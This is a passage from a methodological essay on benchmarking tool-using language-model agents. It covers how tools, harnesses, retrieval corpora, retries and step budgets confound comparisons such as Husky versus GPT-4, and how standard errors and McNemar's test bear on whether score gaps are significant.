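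| Dataset | Tool changed | Worst model | Best model | Difference | Husky's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 49.3 | 77.9 | 28.6 | 13.5 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 23.5 | 41.8 | 18.3 | 10.6 |
| MathQA | Mathematics | 17.6 | 49.1 | 31.5 | 9.8 |
| Google DeepMind Mathematics | Mathematics | 49.1 | 58.2 | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| HuskyQA | Mathematics | 14.0 | 20.9 | 6.9 | 11.3 |
| TabMWP | Code | 42.6 | 77.6 | 35.0 | 5.6 |
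| MATH | Code | 25.6 | 41.8 | 16.2 | 10.6 |
| FinQA | Code | 6.9 | 20.8 | 14.0 | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind Mathematics | Code | 54.5 | 58.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| TAT-QA | Code | 40.5 | 42.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

(The tool changes on MATH used 1,000 of its 5,000 test questions, while the lead comes from all of them.)

In eight of the ten rows, changing the tool affected the score by more than the gap between Husky and its closest competitor. With the weakest mathematics model, Husky would have come last on GSM8K, behind five agents that used Husky's normal tools. Without the routing control, a team could therefore produce a convincing lead just by giving its own agent better tools.

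The largest score differences are bigger than those developers usually face when choosing between tools. On TabMWP, a third code model based on Llama 3 scored 74.5%, only 3.1 points below the best, so nearly all of the 35-point difference is due to one weak model. The tools also matter much less for questions that depend on search. When Kim and colleagues built the planner and all three trained tool models from Llama 3, the agent's score fell from 79.9% to 70.6% on GSM8K, but only from 33.7% to 33.5% on HotpotQA.

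Yin and colleagues found that the choice of tool had a large effect on HotpotQA scores because the tool itself answered the sub-questions. Lumos scored 56.8% with GPT-4 as the question answering tool, nearly 11 points more than with GPT-3.5. Replacing its 7-billion-parameter planner with a 13-billion-parameter one added 4.3 points with GPT-3.5 as the tool but only 0.6 with GPT-4. The measured difference between planners can therefore depend on which tools they share.

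Planners matter too. With the same tools, Husky beat FireAct by 48.4 points on TabMWP, a larger difference than any tool change in the table made. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested planners inside AgentFlow, an agent with separate modules for planning, running tools, checking results and writing the answer. All the modules used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the tests changed only the planner. Using GPT-4o as the planner raised the average score by 5.8 points. Training the small planner to imitate GPT-4o lowered it by 19.0, while reinforcement learning inside the running system raised it by 17.2. Practice with the actual tools helped more than a much larger model did, which also lends some support to the objection about unfamiliar outputs.

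*PSE* (2026) tested models separately in planning, tool selection and execution, and found planning the most sensitive to the choice of model. This doesn't contradict Husky's results, because Husky's mathematics tool is itself a language model that can do most of the reasoning in a school problem. Replacing it is therefore a much bigger change than replacing a calculator.

The number of steps a question requires can also affect the comparison. *ToolMATH* (2026) ran the same models with three methods of organising tool calls. The methods often differed little on problems that needed few steps, and the gaps became clearer on longer ones. A dataset of two-hop questions may therefore be a poor test of planners, even if they all have the same tools.

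### What the comparison with GPT-4 supports

The comparison with GPT-4 had no such control. GPT-4 reasoned step by step without tools, while Husky had tools and had been trained on related questions. The table shows exact match for the rewritten DROP and IIRC questions and accuracy for HuskyQA, in percent.

| System | Tools | Trained on these datasets | DROP | IIRC | HuskyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
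| ReAct with Tulu 2 7B | Husky's | No | 15.0 | 25.5 | 7.2 |
| Lumos | Husky's | No | 21.0 | 30.5 | 9.6 |
| Husky, Llama 2 7B | Husky's | Yes | 26.0 | 33.0 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | None | Not known | 22.0 | 28.0 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | None | Not known | 28.0 | 31.0 | 26.0 |

The results support the conclusion that small open models with tools and relevant training can roughly match GPT-4 without tools on these questions (the lead on HuskyQA is only two questions out of 292). Because the comparison is between complete systems, it doesn't show that Husky plans or uses tools better than GPT-4. Kim and colleagues also conclude that the results reveal gaps in how well frontier models combine tools, but testing a model without tools can't provide evidence of that.

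The ReAct row suggests that tools alone do not explain how Husky matched GPT-4. ReAct used the same tools as Husky, and its planner was a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, but it scored below GPT-4 on all three datasets and 7.5 to 13.7 points below Husky. Some of Husky's lead over ReAct must come from learning to plan with these tools in general and some from practising on these particular kinds of question, but the table doesn't show how much comes from each.

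Without tools, GPT-4 also beat the 7-billion-parameter version of Husky on eight of the eleven other datasets. These included HotpotQA, where GPT-4 scored 39.4% and Husky, using Google, scored 32.7%.

### Designing the missing comparison

Kim and colleagues already had working prompts for a GPT-4 agent from generating Husky's training data. Running it on the three test sets would have taken only 692 more trajectories. A full comparison would include these five systems:

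| System | Tools | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | None | Reported | Shows what GPT-4 can do from memory |
| GPT-4 as planner | All of Husky's modules | Missing | Compares its planning with Husky's |
| GPT-4 as planner, query writer and programmer | Same Google search and Python interpreter | Missing | Tests the best complete system built on GPT-4 |
| Husky trained without DROP, IIRC and HuskyQA | All of Husky's modules | Missing | Shows how much related training helped |
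| Husky | All of Husky's modules | Reported | Provides the result to explain |

Every system should answer the same questions with the same ten-step limit and scoring rule. GPT-4's prompt should include a few worked examples from each dataset's training split, so that its answers are worded like the dataset's. In the version where GPT-4 only plans, Husky's models should write the queries and code and summarise the results. Otherwise GPT-4 would replace several parts of Husky at once.

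Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, made this kind of comparison with newer models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter student on the successful trajectories of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher. Both could run code and search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The teacher averaged 39.5% without tools and 46.0% with them across eight factual and mathematical benchmarks, and the student averaged 42.6% with tools.

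The student therefore beat its teacher only when the teacher had no tools. On HotpotQA, it scored 17.6 points higher than the teacher without tools and 2.0 points lower than the teacher with them. Across the eight benchmarks, it tied the teacher with tools once and scored lower on the other seven. Husky's leads over GPT-4 could easily disappear if GPT-4 were also given tools.

Tools don't always help, though. They lowered the teacher's score on MATH-500 from 79.2% to 69.2% and on Bamboogle from 60.8% to 58.4%. Researchers therefore have to measure GPT-4's score with tools rather than estimate it by adding a typical gain to its score without them.

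### What to fix and what to report

Even with identical tools, two agents can differ in the instructions they receive or the number of attempts they get. The table lists the main conditions for each type of comparison. (For search tools, the documents they can reach belong on the list too.)

| Condition | When comparing planners | When comparing complete systems |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Use the same one, unless the test is about base models | Report the exact version |
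| Tools | Use the same tools and the same models behind them | Report what each tool does and returns |
| Tool descriptions | Give the same information, in a format each planner can use | Publish the prompts and worked examples |
| Step and token budgets | Set the same limits | Report the limits, actual use and cost |
| Retries | Allow the same number and choose the answer the same way | Report both, and count every attempt in the cost |
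| Stopping rule | Treat runs that reach a limit the same way | Report the rule and how often runs reach a limit |

*MedicalHarness* (2026) compares harnesses using the same model, tasks, context window (the amount of text the model can process at once) and time limit. Each harness keeps its own prompts, tool formats, retries and stopping rules because the study is comparing them. To compare planners or models, researchers would have to hold these harness settings fixed too.

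Poor tool descriptions can invalidate a test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Developers usually put more work into connecting their own agent than its competitors. Publishing the prompts lets others check whether a competitor was tested fairly.

### How much the harness can change

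*Wikidata Search Traces* (2026) tested two models on multi-hop questions about the Wikidata database. Each model worked either as an ordinary agent that called tools directly or through a harness that let it write code to explore the database. The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Model | Direct tool calls | Code harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 9 | 19 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 28 | 8 |
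| Qwen's lead | 11 | 9 | |

Changing the harness affected scores about as much as changing the model. If gpt-6-luna had used code and Qwen had called tools directly, they would have scored 19 and 20, and a reader could have concluded that the models were about equally good. The harness helped the models find the right entity more often. Once a model had found it, the model answered correctly at about the same rate with either method.

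In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend testing all models with a single harness or testing every model with every harness, which is called a factorial design. A single harness requires fewer runs, but the ranking may hold only for that harness. They argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from a change of harness.

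This example has limited generality because the six models were the leaders, whose scores were bound to be similar. A wider selection would have shown larger differences between models. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to comparable models and long tasks, which excludes most two-hop questions. *What Does a Harness Buy?* says that a harness effect should be larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same harness, and finds that the direction of the effect changes with the model.

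Search agents show similar effects. *Harness-1* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 in three search harnesses without further training. Recall, the share of relevant material the agent found, was 4.2 points higher in the best harness than in the second-best. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that its agent scored 10.7 points lower on BrowseComp without context management, which keeps a long search history within the context window.

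Published comparisons rarely control for differences in agents' tools. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers nine models and nine benchmarks. Earlier work had tested at least four of those models with the same harness on only two of the benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026) warns that its BrowseComp scores are not strictly comparable because the harness differs between models. Most of the competing scores in *Bathys* come from other developers' reports, and Chen and colleagues treat their own scores as measurements of a model and harness together.

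### Retries and equal budgets

Bathys checks its own answer after a run and tries again if the answer fails the check. Suppose an agent is right with probability $p$ on each attempt, and its check rejects a share $c$ of wrong answers and no right ones. With one retry, the probability of a correct final answer is

$$p + (1-p)\,c\,p.$$

For $p = 0.7$ and $c = 0.5$, this is 80.5%, a gain of more than ten points with no change to the model. The real gain is usually smaller, because an agent that fails a question once is likely to fail it again. The larger Bathys agent scored 72.0% on a Chinese version of BrowseComp without this procedure and 78.2% with it. A competing agent limited to one attempt would be at a disadvantage.

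Some harnesses delete the history when it fills the context window and restart from the original question, which is a less obvious form of retry. *Rufus-Air* counts these restarts as extra computation because they turn one long run into several attempts. It reports the score from a single run with a fixed budget.

Researchers who set a fixed budget still have to decide what to count, such as tool calls or tokens. In the Wikidata test, gpt-6-luna made an average of 15,575 database calls per multi-hop question through the code harness and 13 as an ordinary agent, because one program can make thousands of calls. It used a similar number of tokens either way, about 75,000 with the code harness and 66,000 as an ordinary agent. A limit of 20 database calls would have severely restricted the code harness, while a token limit would have restricted both methods about equally. The number of calls would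 matter more with a paid search engine.

Agents with the same token budget may not use the same amount of it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single models and teams of agents equal budgets of thinking tokens on a set of questions that included four-hop questions from MuSiQue. A single Gemini 2.5 model produced far less visible reasoning than its budget allowed, while a team produced more because it made several calls. The researchers added a version of the single-model prompt that encouraged longer reasoning. Without it, a team could have won because it reasoned more rather than because it divided up the work.

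Raising the step limit may also help little. The *Rufus-Air* agent was right in 88% of BrowseComp runs that finished within 25 steps, 64% of those that took 25 to 50, and less than 30% of longer ones. Stopping every run at 50 steps would therefore have lost a correct answer in less than 30% of the longest and most expensive runs.

*CORE* (2026) provides a well-controlled comparison of three search harnesses, using the same model, document index, settings, judge and context budget for each. Besides accuracy, it reports the number of searches per question, the tokens written per search and the largest amount of text the model had to hold at once. These figures help show whether a more accurate harness also needs more computation.

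Kim and colleagues report no such costs in their comparison with GPT-4. Husky can make up to three calls to small models in each of its ten steps, or about 30 in total, while GPT-4 wrote a single response. Husky would look more expensive if we counted only calls, but its models are so much smaller that it may still have been cheaper to run.

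## What the search tool can find

The retrieval corpus is the collection of documents that an agent's search tool can return. Two agents with the same planner, prompts and step limit face very different tasks if one searches ten paragraphs and the other searches the whole web. Published scores on HotpotQA and MuSiQue come from three kinds of corpus, and papers don't always make clear which kind they used.

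| Setting | What the agent can reach | Is the evidence there? | Can others repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied paragraphs | Ten or twenty paragraphs per question | Always | Yes |
| Fixed corpus | Thousands to millions of documents | Only if the corpus includes it | Yes, with the same documents and search software |
| Live web | Whatever the search engine returns that day | Usually | Not exactly |

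When a model is given the paragraphs, the difficulty lies in ignoring the irrelevant ones. In *PRISM*, Nahid and Rafiei (2025) gave GPT-4o all ten paragraphs for each HotpotQA question, and it scored 44.2% by exact match. It scored 64.8% when it received only the supporting facts, so the extra text lowered its score by about 20 points even though the ten paragraphs contained all the supporting facts.

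Fixed corpora differ greatly in size. The agent in *State-Centric Decision Process* searched about 5.2 million Wikipedia abstracts for HotpotQA but only about 84,000 paragraphs for MuSiQue, all taken from MuSiQue itself. The smaller corpus has far fewer passages that could appear in the search results in place of the relevant ones.

The live web is much larger, but an agent may see very little of it. Husky, for example, took only Google's answer box or first result, so it missed facts that appeared only on lower-ranked pages unless its planner tried another query.

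### When questions and documents have different dates

A dataset's answers reflect what was true when its creators collected them. If the corpus is older than the dataset, it may lack pages needed to answer the questions. For example, 2WikiMultihopQA appeared in 2020, but many researchers test agents on a copy of Wikipedia from 2018.

If the corpus is newer than the dataset, the facts may have changed. For the IIRC question about Tulsa's population, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia is more likely than the live web to lead to the gold answer, because it can't contain the 2020 census figure.

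*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) matched the titles of the articles behind HotpotQA and MuSiQue to a recent release of Wikipedia. It kept 7,343 of 7,405 HotpotQA questions and 2,409 of 2,417 MuSiQue questions, and dropped the others because no gold evidence remained. So nearly all the articles still exist, but a matching title doesn't prove that the article still contains the sentence a question depends on.

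### Training on a corpus with missing documents

In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (May 2026), Zhao, Ding and colleagues checked the 2018 Wikipedia copy for the supporting documents listed in the training and validation splits of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, and found that 295,331 were missing. Of the 9,000 training questions they had sampled from the three datasets, 3,321 had gold evidence that an agent could not retrieve.

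They trained Qwen3-8B on these questions with four reinforcement learning methods, which differ in how they assign credit to the steps of an attempt:

- **Search-R1** rewards an exact match of the final answer and gives every step the same credit.
- **GiGPO** also compares steps that different attempts took from similar situations.
- **IGPO** rewards each search for how much it raises the model's probability of producing the gold answer.
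- **Tree-GRPO** branches several attempts from the same partial trajectory and compares how the branches end.

During Search-R1 training, the agent correctly answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions with missing evidence at least once in eight attempts. It got all eight attempts right on 831 of them and had mixed results on the other 866. Eight attempts with equal rewards give no training signal, so the missing evidence did little harm on questions the agent always failed. But the 866 questions with mixed results, nearly 10% of all training questions, did give a signal, and it may have rewarded guessing from memory.

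Some of those correct answers may have come from legitimate searches, since another article can state the same fact. Others may have been lucky guesses, because some questions are yes-or-no.

Zhao and colleagues then added the missing documents to make a completed corpus. They used each method to train one agent on each corpus, then tested every agent on both. The test used 4,125 questions from the three datasets as well as Bamboogle and PopQA (a set of single-fact questions). The table shows average exact match in percent.

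| Method | Trained and tested on completed corpus | Trained on 2018 copy, tested on completed corpus | Trained on completed corpus, tested on 2018 copy | Trained and tested on 2018 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 49.5 | 43.7 | 39.9 | 36.2 |
| IGPO | 49.1 | 43.7 | 40.5 | 36.4 |
| GiGPO | 47.2 | 44.1 | 37.8 | 36.9 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.6 | 42.6 | 35.6 | 35.8 |

When tested on the completed corpus, agents trained on the incomplete corpus scored 2 to 6 points lower than agents trained on the completed one. Zhao and colleagues describe this drop as larger than the differences between the methods. That is right for Search-R1, IGPO and GiGPO, which lost 3.1 to 5.8 points but scored within 2.3 points of one another on the completed corpus. Tree-GRPO is an exception, because it lost only 2.1 points and trailed the best method by 4.9.

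The corpus used for testing mattered even more. The same Search-R1 agent scored 49.5% on the completed corpus and 39.9% on the 2018 copy. About three fifths of the drop came from 2WikiMultihopQA, where the agent's score fell from 70.6% to 46.0%. Two papers that test the same agent on different corpora could therefore report scores almost ten points apart.

The incomplete corpus also hid differences between the methods. Search-R1 came first when training and testing used the completed corpus, but third when both used the 2018 copy. All four methods scored within about one point of each other on the 2018 copy, so a researcher who used only that copy could reasonably have concluded that they were equally good.

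To check that the missing documents were the cause, Zhao and colleagues removed the 3,321 affected questions from the training data and retrained every method on both corpora. The gap between the corpora shrank to between 0.2 and 1.0 points. Every method also scored 1.4 to 4.2 points higher than it had after training on all 9,000 questions with the 2018 copy, so the affected questions had made training worse.

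The study did not include live search, because about 100 training runs with a paid search service would have cost too much. The live web probably contains most of the missing pages. Researchers who use a fixed corpus can check before training how many questions lack their evidence, and report the number.

### The format of a search request

The format a model must use for its search requests can also change which method looks best. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with two formats. One was a JSON object that named the search function and its arguments, which the model had learned to write in its original training, and the other was a plain query between two tags.

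Search-R1 scored higher than GiGPO with the JSON format (49.5% to 47.2%) but lower with tags (42.4% to 45.4%), where it came last of the four methods. A team that trained its own agent with one format and compared it with a baseline trained with the other could mistake the effect of the format for a better training method. But using one format for every model isn't always possible. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B could not write JSON reliably, and its training with that format failed completely.

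### Copying a score from another paper

Researchers often copy a competing system's published score instead of running the system again. *State-Centric Decision Process* reports 58.3% exact match on HotpotQA for its own agent and 54.2% for PRISM, and describes both as searching a corpus of 5 million paragraphs. But Nahid and Rafiei explain that PRISM selects from the paragraphs supplied with each question. (Elsewhere they describe their HotpotQA test as using full-corpus retrieval, so the mistake is easy to make.)

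PRISM had the easier retrieval task, so the newer agent's lead of 4.1 points may understate its advantage, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the lead comes from better planning. On MuSiQue, the newer agent led 41.4% to 31.2%, but it searched the small corpus of 84,000 paragraphs and knew how many hops each question needed.

Nahid and Rafiei also copied scores, and the mismatch favoured their own system. They compared PRISM's 54.2% with 49.3% for IRCoT, a 2023 method that alternates reasoning with searches of a large corpus. IRCoT used GPT-3, while PRISM used the much stronger GPT-4o. They also report that PRISM found 90.9% of the needed HotpotQA passages, compared with 72.8% for IRCoT, but PRISM selected from ten supplied paragraphs, and keeping all ten would have found 100%.

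Copied scores for the same baseline can even differ between papers. IRCoT's exact match on MuSiQue is 26.5% in the PRISM paper and 34.2% in *State-Centric Decision Process*. Rerunning the baseline on the same corpus avoids these problems. If that isn't practical, the results table should give the search setting and model used for each copied score.

### BrowseComp-Plus

A shared corpus lets researchers change the agent and the search method separately. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built one for BrowseComp, whose questions come with answers but no source pages. They gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model, which searched the web for pages supporting every clue in the question.

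Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages. They marked the text that supported each clue and judged whether the pages together established the answer. When evidence was missing, they searched for it for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The final benchmark has 830 questions. Chen and colleagues dropped the others, mostly because o3 found no evidence, a page could not be downloaded, or the annotators could not find all the missing evidence.

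The corpus contains 100,195 documents. On average, each question has 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer and are called gold documents. Each question also has about 76 distracting documents, which came from Google searches for parts of the question.

When GPT-4.1 received all the evidence documents directly, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, and annotators confirmed that the rest were answerable too. This is good evidence that the corpus is complete.

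Chen and colleagues mainly compared two retrievers, the programs that choose which documents a search returns. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a dense retriever, which represents queries and documents as lists of numbers and can match text with similar meaning but different wording. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The table shows the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct.

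| Model | With BM25 | With the dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high reasoning effort | 28.7 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Search-R1, 32 billion parameters | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 |

The dense retriever helped every model and changed their ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 when all three used BM25, but below both when they used the dense retriever. If each model had used its own retriever, o3 could also have ranked above GPT-5.

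Qwen3-32B scored 83.3% when it received the evidence directly, only about ten points below GPT-4.1. With the dense retriever, it scored 25 points below GPT-4.1 and searched less than once per question on average. It could read the evidence fairly well, so its main weakness was in searching.

### Newer results on the same corpus

BM25 turned out to be less of a handicap than these results suggest. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, adjusted its settings for long documents. For a query $q$ and document $d$, BM25 calculates a score proportional to

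$$\sum_{t \in q} \mathrm{idf}(t)\,\frac{f_t}{f_t + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,|d|/L\right)},$$

where $f_t$ is the number of times word $t$ occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length and $L$ is the average length. The factor $\mathrm{idf}(t)$ is larger for rare words. The setting $b$ controls how strongly length counts against a document, and $k_1$ controls how much repeated words add.

Hsu and colleagues set $k_1 = 25$. In a document of average length, ten mentions of a word then count 7.4 times as much as one mention, compared with 1.8 times if $k_1 = 1$. The high value makes sense for their corpus because its documents average more than 5,000 words, and a single mention in a document that long may be incidental.

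Hsu and colleagues also let the agent open documents and page through up to 1,000 results per search, while the original agents saw only the beginnings of five documents. With GPT-5 and BM25, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 74.6%, slightly above the original GPT-5 agent with the dense retriever (73.0%). The scores for the original agents differ from the 55.9% and 70.1% in the table because Hsu and colleagues rescored those runs with a different judge. The cost of the whole test fell from about $400 to $95. With GPT-5.5, their agent reached 83.1%.

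*CORE* reports strong results for Tongyi-DeepResearch, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters. The model scored 4.6% without tools, 62.6% with a basic dense search and 80.1% with the full CORE harness. The 4.6% score shows that it could rarely answer from memory. The 80.1% score is close to GPT-5.5's 83.1%, but the two are not directly comparable because the models used different retrievers and harnesses, even though they searched the same corpus.

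### Reproducibility and realism

With a fixed corpus, every agent searches the same documents, and researchers can repeat a test years later without paying for a search service. They can also measure how much of the needed evidence an agent found. A commercial search engine changes its index and ranking without notice, and it may return pages where the test answers have leaked. Anyone who runs the Husky agent today will get different Google results from those Kim and colleagues got in 2024, even with the same models.

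A strong argument for live search is that people use agents on the live web. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, point out that a fixed corpus leaves out some of the behaviour of open search. BrowseComp-Plus excludes pages that could not be downloaded and questions whose evidence o3 and the annotators could not find. These may be the cases that test a search agent hardest.

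Its corpus is also tiny compared with the web. To see whether this matters, Chen and colleagues added general web pages until the corpus was nearly 100 times as large. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the dense retriever and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. Chen and colleagues conclude that the original corpus is large enough, since the dense retriever still performed better. But its lead with Qwen3-32B shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7, and they tested only two weak agents this way.

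A clean corpus also lacks the false claims that agents encounter on the web. *DRNoise* (2026) tests how agents handle such claims, using 100 questions whose answers require combining several business records. One question asks which supplier held a safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. Together, the records show that it was Brindle Components, but no single document states this. The test then adds one short article that wrongly names Orison Fabrication.

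Adding one such document per question lowered the accuracy of the four strongest models by 66 to 88 points. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, although all the correct records were still available. The test is deliberately harsh because only the false article answers the question directly, while on the web other pages might state the correct answer. Still, the results show that a high score on a clean corpus is weak evidence of how well an agent handles a plausible false page.

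Researchers comparing planners or retrievers are better off with a fixed corpus. To choose an agent for public use, they also need to test with live search. They should run all the agents in the same period and save every query and result, so that others can at least check what each agent saw.

### Finding out where a search failed

An agent may answer wrongly because the search didn't return the right page, because the agent didn't open that page, or because it misused what it read. It may also run out of steps before answering. The table shows how to tell these failures apart.

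| Failure | Sign in the trajectory | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | No supporting page appears in the results | Put the right page at the top of the results |
| Opening | The page appears but the agent never opens it | Put the key passage directly into the agent's context |
| Use of evidence | The agent has the passage but gives a wrong answer | Give the model the passage without any search tools |
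| Completion | The agent reaches its limit without an answer | Count these runs separately from wrong answers |

Hsu and colleagues recorded which documents the agent's searches returned, which ones it saw as excerpts, and which ones it opened or cited. GPT-5.5's searches returned 94.7% of the evidence documents, but the agent saw excerpts from only 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. The 94.7% figure counts every document in rankings of up to 1,000, so it isn't comparable with the recall of an agent that receives five documents.

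These records can rule out some explanations for a model's low score. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw excerpts from 58.2% of the evidence documents and Claude Opus 4.7 from 43.3%, but Opus was more accurate (69.8% against 54.8%), so Haiku's lower score can't be explained by finding fewer documents. Opus may have used the evidence better, needed less of it or remembered more.

Records alone don't show which document led to an answer, so Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, 2026) changed what agents received. They ran two open models, Nemotron and Qwen3.5, on about 25 BrowseComp-Plus questions that each model had previously answered wrongly without searching. In half of the runs, the conversation included the model's earlier wrong answer. The percentages in the table come from the other half of the runs, and the accuracy gains combine both halves.

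| Result | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold page appeared in an ordinary search | 42% | 44% |
| Agent opened a decisive source in an ordinary search | 19% | 24% |
| Agent opened a decisive source when the gold page was listed first | 38% | 40% |
| Accuracy gain from listing the gold page first | 10 points | 22 points |
| Accuracy gain from supplying the decisive passage | 26 points | 57 points |

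Both agents usually failed to open a decisive source even with the gold page at the top of the first results, so a better retriever would not fix this. In a related test on 100 questions, returning 20 results per search instead of five raised recall of gold documents by 8.6 points but accuracy by only 0.5 points, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

When given the passage, Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs. Nemotron also had the passage from the start, but in 19 of 51 runs it kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer. It answered 89% of the same questions correctly from the same passages when it had no search tools, so its main problem in these runs was a failure to stop searching.

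Nemotron also had trouble using evidence when the conversation contained a wrong answer. Without search tools, it scored 73.2% on a larger set of questions when given passages that included the answer. Its score fell to 57.2% when the conversation also included its own earlier wrong answer, stated confidently. Three other models scored above 92% either way.

A search may fail because the query is poor, so it helps to compare queries written from the same search history. Zhao and colleagues did this with trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-8B. The untrained model's queries retrieved 41.7% of the supporting documents, while the Search-R1 agent's queries retrieved 37.2%. Only training with GiGPO improved the queries, raising the share of supporting documents retrieved from 40.0% to 49.6%, although the Search-R1 agent had a higher final score than the GiGPO agent.

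Husky never opens web pages, so an evaluator can diagnose its searches using only the query, the text Google returned and the sentence that Husky's rewriting model produced from that text. If Google's text contains the needed fact but the sentence doesn't, a better search engine would not have helped.

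## How large a difference must be to count

On the 200 rewritten DROP questions, Husky answered 52 correctly and GPT-4 answered 44. Another 200 questions of the same kind might have favoured GPT-4, because any sample includes some questions that happen to suit one system. This sampling error would remain even if Kim and colleagues had given both systems the same tools.

### The standard error of a score

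Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set of similar questions. An agent's score on the sample is then an estimate of its score on the whole set. If the agent answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

In about 95% of samples, the measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. The table shows the values for a score near 50%, where the standard error is largest.

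| Questions | Example | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | Bamboogle | 4.5 | ±8.8 |
| 200 | Husky's DROP test | 3.5 | ±6.9 |
| 1,000 | Husky's HotpotQA test | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
| 7,405 | HotpotQA's development split | 0.6 | ±1.1 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The standard error formula for accuracy applies only to answers marked right or wrong. For token F1, researchers have to calculate the standard error from the spread of the individual scores.

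The claim that Husky matches GPT-4 at mixed-tool reasoning is about more than the 200 questions tested, so it has to allow for sampling error, even though nobody drew those questions from a larger set. Husky's 52 out of 200 would need no such allowance as a result on those questions alone, but few people care about them in particular.

### Husky's lead over GPT-4

Husky scored 26.0% on the DROP questions, with a standard error of 3.10 points, and GPT-4 scored 22.0%, with a standard error of 2.93. If the two systems had answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

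$$\sqrt{3.10^2 + 2.93^2} \approx 4.3 \text{ points}.$$

The lead of 4 points is smaller than its standard error, and the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 12 points. Kim and colleagues give the lead as 3 points in their introduction, but their results table shows 4. On the IIRC questions, Husky led 33.0% to 28.0%, with a standard error of 4.6 points and an interval from −4 to 14. Averaging the two leads gives 4.5 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the 95% interval still includes zero.

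So the data do not establish that Husky was better than GPT-4 on these questions. They don't establish that the two were equal either, since they are also consistent with a true lead of ten points.

Husky's lead over FireAct on HotpotQA was also 5 points, but that test had 1,000 questions. The standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the lead.

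### Comparing the agents question by question

Husky and GPT-4 answered the same questions. Questions that are hard for both lower both scores and leave the difference unchanged. A paired analysis removes this shared variation by comparing the two systems on each question.

McNemar's test is the standard paired method for right-or-wrong answers. The table below uses the real totals for DROP, but the four counts inside are invented.

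| Invented counts | GPT-4 right | GPT-4 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky right | 30 | 22 | 52 |
| Husky wrong | 14 | 134 | 148 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

The test uses only the 36 questions on which one system was right and the other wrong. If the systems were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour Husky as GPT-4. A split at least as uneven as the observed 22 to 14 would then occur about 24% of the time, far above the usual threshold of 5%. With these counts, pairing lowers the standard error from 4.3 to 3.0 points, but the lead is still too small to count.

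Papers need to release per-question results for this test, because total scores don't show how many questions only one of the two agents answered correctly. If the agents score 52 and 44, that number could be as low as 8 or as high as 96.

But the totals do show how few disagreements a significant result would require. An eight-question lead passes the 5% threshold only if there are at most 12 disagreements, meaning GPT-4 got no more than two questions right that Husky missed. That is hard to believe when the systems are so different, with one searching the web and the other answering from memory. On IIRC, the limit is five such questions. A paired test would therefore probably not make Husky's lead significant on either dataset.

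### Questions that share a passage or a fact

The formulas so far assume independent questions, but DROP has many questions about each passage. An agent that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this grouping. In one test of Anthropic models on 9,622 DROP questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44.

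How much clustering affects Husky's test depends on how Kim and colleagues chose the 200 questions, which they don't explain. A random draw from a split of that size would cover about 170 passages, so clustering would matter little. It would matter more if they took the first 200 questions in a file, which would cover only about a dozen passages.

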